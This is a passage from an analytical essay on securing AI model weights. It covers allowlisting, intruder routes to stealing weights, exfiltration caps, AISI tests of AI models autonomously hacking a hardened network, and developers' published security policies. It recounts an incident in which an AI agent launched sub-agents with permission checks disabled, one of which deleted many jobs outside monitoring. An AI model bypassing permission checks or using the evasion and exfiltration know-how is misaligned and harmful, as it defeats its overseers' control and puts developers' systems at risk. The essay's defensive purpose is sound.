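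| Starting tools | Anything runs | The intruder's own programs fail, but the shell, Python and copying tools run | Only programs in the image run |
| Gaining privileges | The intruder can bring a program that exploits a kernel flaw | The intruder has to reach the flaw through a listed program, such as Python | The intruder has to reach it from inside a program that is already running |
| Reading the weights | The intruder copies the file | The intruder copies the file with a listed tool | The file is encrypted, so the intruder must take over the serving program, the kernel or the key service |
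| Sending them out | Any connection will do | Any connection that a listed tool can open will do | The intruder can use the serving program's connections, at whatever speed the network allows |

The allowlist on the second server may delay a skilled intruder by only a few minutes. It is more effective against automated malware, which typically relies on its own program and has no fallback if that program can't start. The third server blocks the easy routes, so an intruder who still wants the weights has to find a flaw in approved software or gain control over the people and systems that approve it.

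### Misusing tools that are already there

State attackers have worked for years without bringing in many programs of their own. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, and other agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Windows' built-in network administration tools, which let it blend in with routine activity and leave less evidence in the logs. A later advisory, covered in TechRadar's *Chinese Volt Typhoon hackers were able to infiltrate US critical infrastructure systems*, reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, partly by using stolen accounts.

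An allowlist that accepts everything Microsoft ships with Windows would let these tools run. Monitoring for their misuse is also hard, because administrators use the same commands every day. NCSC-NZ's *Identifying and mitigating Living Off the Land (LOTL) techniques*, New Zealand's page for the joint guidance, notes that several of the agencies behind it used built-in tools in their own test attacks to get "undetected, persistent access". The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends, among other things, limiting or removing dynamic code execution, in which a program runs code that it receives or creates after it has started. Python scripts and notebooks are the obvious examples on an AI developer's machines.

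A machine that holds model weights is easier to defend than an office network in this respect, because it does few things. If its only jobs are to answer model requests and send logs, a command that lists user accounts has no legitimate purpose and should raise an alarm. The developer can also replace general tools with narrow ones. A backup program that can copy any file to any address is nearly as useful to an intruder as a program written for theft, but one that can copy only log files to a single server is much less useful.

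### Taking over a program that is already running

The intruder on the third server might send the weight-serving program a malformed request. Suppose the program sets aside 4,000 bytes for one part of a request and, because of a programming error, doesn't check that part's length. A longer part overwrites the neighbouring memory, and a carefully constructed one can make the program carry out the intruder's instructions.

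The program already has its certificate, the decryption key and the decrypted weights. No new program starts and no file changes, so neither dm-verity nor the TPM's measurements reveal the intrusion.

Developers can make such errors less common by writing the program in a language that checks memory access automatically, such as Rust. They can also split the program into two processes. The first converts users' text into token numbers, and the second holds the weights and accepts only lists of valid token numbers. An intruder who takes over the first process can send the model requests but needs another flaw to read the second one's memory. Linux can bar the second process from starting programs or opening new network connections. An intruder who controls that process then has to attack the kernel or smuggle the weights out through ordinary replies.

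### Administrators who can change the rules

In a typical company network, servers called domain controllers manage everyone's accounts and send security settings to the Windows machines. If the allowlist is one of those settings, an intruder who controls a domain controller can add a program to the list or turn off the check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a recent case in which intruders with long-term access to a victim's network had compromised its domain controllers.

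A smaller change may be enough. Antivirus products let administrators exclude chosen files or folders from scanning. *Hackers Abuse Microsoft Defender Exclusions to Hide Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports on attackers who exploited this. Exceptions to an allowlist deserve suspicion for the same reason.

On the third server, the policy is part of the signed image, so administrator rights on that machine aren't enough to loosen it. The people who sign images, approve measurements and run the key service control the policy.

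Those people need accounts that ordinary domain administrators can't reset. Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to weights to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This is a good defence against one stolen account, as long as no single administrator can register new security keys for other employees.

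### Evidence that allowlisting prevents intrusions

The best-known figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also advises on cybersecurity. In guidance from the 2010s, it said four measures together could prevent at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it responded to. The four were allowlisting, updating applications, updating operating systems and restricting administrator rights. In 2017 the agency expanded the list to the "Essential Eight", which kept allowlisting under the name "application control".

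The 85% figure is weaker evidence for allowlisting than it looks. It applies to the whole package, so it doesn't show what allowlisting would achieve alone. The agency judged what would have happened in past cases, without a comparison group. Attackers blocked by an allowlist might have switched to built-in tools. The cases also exclude intrusions that nobody noticed.

A better test would give the same attackers two networks that are identical except that only one has an allowlist. *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) studies allowlisting policy with a model of a hypothetical government agency. A model like this can help an organization compare policies, but it can't show how often real intruders fail.

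Anthropic describes allowlisting as "particularly effective" against unauthorized or malicious software, citing industry experience but no numbers. It says that on its own devices, allowlisting and monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". This more modest claim fits the comparison of the three servers.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) also makes a theoretical argument for allowlisting, which is that an allowlist doesn't need to recognize an attack, whereas a list of known attacks can't detect an unknown one. The paper argues that allowlisting can work on constrained devices but is impractical on general-purpose computers, which have too many legitimate uses. A server that only runs a model is much closer to a constrained device.

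### AI models against a hardened network

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is relevant to all of these defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

The models had to recover the stored password hash of the research domain's administrator, which would give them control of its Windows machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give the main figures:

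| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network's services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. In April, AISI's best result was Claude Mythos Preview taking over a much weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts.

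Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking. Automatic protection was running on the network's machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. A router configuration mistake let the models reach internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into outer machines. The software lacked updates from September onward. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a separate protected area, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. But Zorz notes that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

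Active defenders might have made a large difference. In August, CISA published the results of staged attacks on two organizations. Its team got into both, but a water facility quickly isolated the intrusion, while a government organization failed to act on its alerts (Starks, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, 2026). The team still reached domain-level control at both (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026), so stopping the first attempt didn't make the water facility's network secure.

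The safeguards are a less durable obstacle because people can run an open-weight model on their own computers without its developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests in which such models were four to five months behind the leading closed models on narrow hacking tasks and further behind on simulated networks.

An allowlist on the target can do little about tools that run elsewhere. In the Zero Energy test, the models attacked services over the network from their own computer, where they could write and run any program they liked. An allowlist on the company's machines would have hindered them only when the attack needed a new program on one of those machines. The test doesn't show that the models could steal weights from the third server, because Zero Energy is a Windows company network and not a fixed Linux server.

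RAND's lowest category of attacker, the hobbyist, has up to $1,000, enough for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. RAND drew up its scale in 2024, when skill and labour made this kind of attack expensive. A hobbyist can't currently get that model with its safeguards off, but a developer that plans its defences around attackers' budgets should assume that expertise will keep getting cheaper.

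### When approved software has many flaws

The third server protects the weights only if an intruder can't find a usable flaw in its approved software, and AI models are getting better at finding such flaws. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges, the most difficult group.

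Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Many of those probably don't affect a server with few programs and a small kernel. But the developer has to work out which ones do, then build, sign and approve a new image and restart every server. In the earlier example of 5,000 servers, the restarts alone took 50 hours, more than three times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over the test network.

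Most AI-assisted attacks so far have been less inventive. The same agency reported a "marked rise" in them since September but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). During security evaluations over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Ordinary controls on passwords and programs therefore still stop many such attacks, even if they can't be the last line of defence for model weights.

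### Fewer approved programs and slower exits

A short allowlist gives an intruder fewer flaws to look for. Suppose each approved program has an independent 1% chance per year of containing a flaw that an intruder finds and can use. A server with 200 approved programs then has an 87% chance of at least one such flaw in a year, while a server with 10 has just under a 10% chance. If better AI raises the chance per program to 5%, the server with 200 programs is almost certain to have a usable flaw, and the server with 10 has a 40% chance. These percentages are invented, and flaws aren't always independent because programs that share a library can share its flaws, but a shorter list still lowers the risk.

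RAND observes that most uses of model weights don't require flexible access to the whole file, so only a few programs need permission to read it. Other programs can use what RAND calls "copy-resistant interfaces", such as a service that accepts a prompt and returns only the model's answer.

Since 40% is still far too high, the developer also has to plan for an intruder who controls an approved program. Even if enforcement is working perfectly, a limit on outbound data is one of the few controls that still apply to such an intruder.

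Suppose a service sends 10,000 users at once 50 tokens a second each, at 4 bytes per token. That is 2 megabytes a second. If outgoing traffic were capped at exactly this rate, an intruder who used the whole connection could send out a terabyte of weights in just under six days, but users would stop getting answers and somebody would notice. An intruder who used only 1% of the connection would need 579 days, or about 145 if compression cut the weights to a quarter of their size.

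Volt Typhoon kept its access for years, so a cap this high protects the weights only if the developer also looks for the intruder. For example, the developer can rerun a random sample of requests on another server and compare the results with the original replies. Weights hidden in the replies would show up as differences. The comparison has to allow for small numerical variations between accelerators, which leaves an intruder some room to hide data, but much less than they might have with 1% of the traffic.

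The cap must cover the encrypted weights too. A decryption key is typically 32 bytes long, so an intruder who takes over the serving program can send it out in a single reply. If an encrypted copy of the weights is in ordinary storage with a fast connection, the intruder can download that copy and decrypt it elsewhere.

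## What AI developers and published standards say about software control

The third server in that comparison, with its signed image and a key released only after attestation, is an invented example. RAND asks for some of that server's features at the upper security levels. Anthropic also reports using an allowlist on employees' devices, but its public statements don't mention one on servers.

### RAND's requirements for software

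At security level 3, RAND recommends that developers minimize the code that accesses the weights. Level 4 adds strict application allowlisting and SLSA Level 3 for all software in use. Level 5 also restricts which suppliers the software may come from.

Applying SLSA Level 3 to all software is much harder than applying it only to the developer's own programs, because it then covers those programs' dependencies too. A developer can't write trustworthy build provenance for a closed-source library that NVIDIA compiled, so it would have to persuade NVIDIA to supply the provenance or do without the library. RAND wrote before SLSA 1.2 graded source code separately, so its Level 3 presumably refers to the build and doesn't require a second person to review the code.

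RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight as senior security staff and six in other senior roles. Another six were government security specialists. The experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. RAND warns that including a recommendation in its report doesn't mean every expert supported it, so the levels are better read as RAND's synthesis than as a consensus.

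The draft SL5 Standard applies a deny-by-default rule, under which software may not run unless someone has explicitly approved it.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers to authorize only the software and people that need access to unreleased weights, and to review that access at least every six months. It also suggests attested hardware environments for protecting weights in use. Developers may choose other measures that achieve the same aims. Binary authorization would be a strong way to restrict access to authorized software, but a developer might try to do this with ordinary permissions on a service identity, which don't establish what code is running.

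Companies that sign the code must also write a safety framework. According to METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, the framework must include a "high-level description" of the measures the company has taken or planned. METR interprets this as covering how the company will meet the code's commitments on reducing risk. A company could probably satisfy this requirement by writing that it uses allowlisting, without listing the machines or the exceptions.

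California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework under this law describes how the company protects model weights.

### Anthropic's allowlist

In October 2024 Anthropic described nonbinding plans for a stricter tier of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's level 3. The plans included binary authorization "on every endpoint" and provenance for software packages, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). An endpoint usually means a laptop or phone, and the plans use the word elsewhere for employees' equipment.

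Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with more than 100 security controls, including allowlisting. Its report from that month presents the allowlist as a defence against attacks on employee devices. Engineers must cryptographically sign every commit to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. The build pipeline verifies signatures and uses the SLSA framework, but the report doesn't give an SLSA level.

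Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is more explicit about which machines are covered, saying that only pre-approved software can run "on employee devices". This still gives the weights some indirect protection. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, so an intruder with a stolen password also needs one of those devices, where the allowlist should block unapproved malware. The device allowlist doesn't control what the intruder can run on a server after logging in. An engineer's laptop may also need Python and newly compiled programs, and neither report explains how the allowlist handles them.

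By August 2026 Anthropic had published a second risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, lists binary allowlisting among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version of the report without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the allowlist has a known weakness.

Google's account of Borg describes a different kind of control, since it covers jobs on servers:

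| Developer | Date | Control stated | Machines covered | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2024 | Policy check on a job's code and configuration | Borg servers, with exceptions and other controls for some machine-learning work | Google's own account |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Planned binary authorization | "Every endpoint"; servers not mentioned | Not applicable to a plan |
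| Anthropic | May 2025 | Allowlisting, signed commits and a build pipeline that verifies signatures | Allowlisting on "Anthropic devices"; servers not mentioned | Audits of the early design and general security certifications; no separate result for allowlisting |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Only pre-approved software can run | Employee devices; servers not mentioned | None stated alongside the control |
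| Anthropic | August 2026 | Allowlisting, as one of ten controls | Not specified in ai.rud.is' summary | No review requested by Anthropic's oversight trust at publication |

Anthropic doesn't say whether its servers have such a check. It may enforce signatures there and prefer not to describe the method to attackers, but outsiders can't count a control that nobody has described. A check in the build pipeline isn't evidence of one on the server, and an intruder already on the server can bypass the pipeline.

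The certifications, which include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, add only a little because they cover a company's security programme in general. Anthropic says that outside auditors made "important suggestions" about its early ASL-3 design, but it doesn't say what they were. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

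### Exceptions and an agent outside the controls

In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. It also wanted to better measure whether staff resolved exceptions on time. It didn't say how many exceptions existed or whether any applied to the allowlist.

An incident in the August report shows how an exception can persist unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents. According to ai.rud.is, the company discovered them only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

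An allowlist might not have helped, because the agent software was presumably approved and the change was in how it was started. On Borg, a rule requiring reviewed configuration could have caught such an unreviewed option, but only if the agents had started as separate jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

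### What Anthropic commits to and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Read literally, that recommendation would include strict allowlisting and SLSA Level 3 for all software.

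Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but reserves the right to change the specific controls. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments therefore apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

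This argument is more convincing when applied to pausing development than to allowlisting code on servers that only answer model requests, because allowlisting there would hardly slow research. It is stronger for training and interpretability work, where strict rules would slow a developer down.

Anthropic has begun to measure that cost. Its *Previous goals* describes a project to simulate isolated networks at very small scale and find out how much they would slow the company's work. Anthropic also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but did not choose that study as one of its two projects in April 2026. In May, it postponed the first stage of the isolation project to focus on more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

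By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. Its roadmap reports that staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, though they hadn't focused on the matching physical security. The company now plans to run some inference systems, which answer users' requests, in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also started putting the project's controls into production, but it hasn't published the productivity loss it measured. That figure would be useful to other developers because RAND's experts disagreed most about productivity.

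The second project checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Its prototype already runs on production systems. The check would help reveal whether someone had replaced or altered the model, but it would not detect a thief who only copies the weights, because copying leaves the outputs unchanged.

### The dispute over weights at cloud providers

Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A critic has argued that using these clouds violates Anthropic's own security standard. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", and all three cloud companies have a commercial interest in a rival's model. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could get prolonged physical access to the servers. The critic thought such an attempt unlikely, but argued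 that the standard covers it and that today's servers wouldn't withstand it.

Anthropic's staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company deploys its models, including the clouds, but declined to discuss individual partners. Under Anthropic's May 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls. The report's examples include code review by several people, integrity verification, audit logs and protection against insiders. Allowlisting isn't among the examples, though integrity verification could include something similar.

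The other reply was that the standard doesn't cover this threat. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's staff argued that security specialists use "insider" for anyone with authorized access, including people at a partner company.

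The critic replied that ordinary readers would take "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. The policy's wording gives this some support, because it lists "internal employees" among the covered attackers and deals with partners' environments in a separate requirement. An Anthropic employee then said that the exclusion was meant for people with authorized access to the weights. That narrower reading creates a new problem for Anthropic, because it would no longer exclude a data-centre technician who can reach the server but has no permission to read the weights. The employee doubted that such a person could copy the weights, but wasn't certain.

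The critic has the better case on the wording, because Anthropic could have named cloud providers in the exclusion if it meant to exclude them. The February 2026 risk report didn't settle the question, since it kept the same definition and still listed corporate espionage among the threats it covers.

It's harder to judge whether a provider could take the weights. Amazon says its main server design gives its own staff no way to read customers' data, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. That is good evidence that an administrator couldn't take the weights by misusing a login. It's weaker evidence that a team able to modify the hardware couldn't take them, because the cheap attacks on memory worked against Intel and AMD processors. Those attacks don't show that Amazon's servers are vulnerable in the same way. A provider caught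 stealing from a customer would also face prosecution and could lose much of its business.

Neither binary authorization nor remote attestation can settle the dispute while the provider physically controls the hardware. Anthropic could use its own data centres instead, but it would then be responsible for all of their security. In October Anthropic added goals for physical security and platform security as it builds data centres and runs more software directly on physical servers. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.
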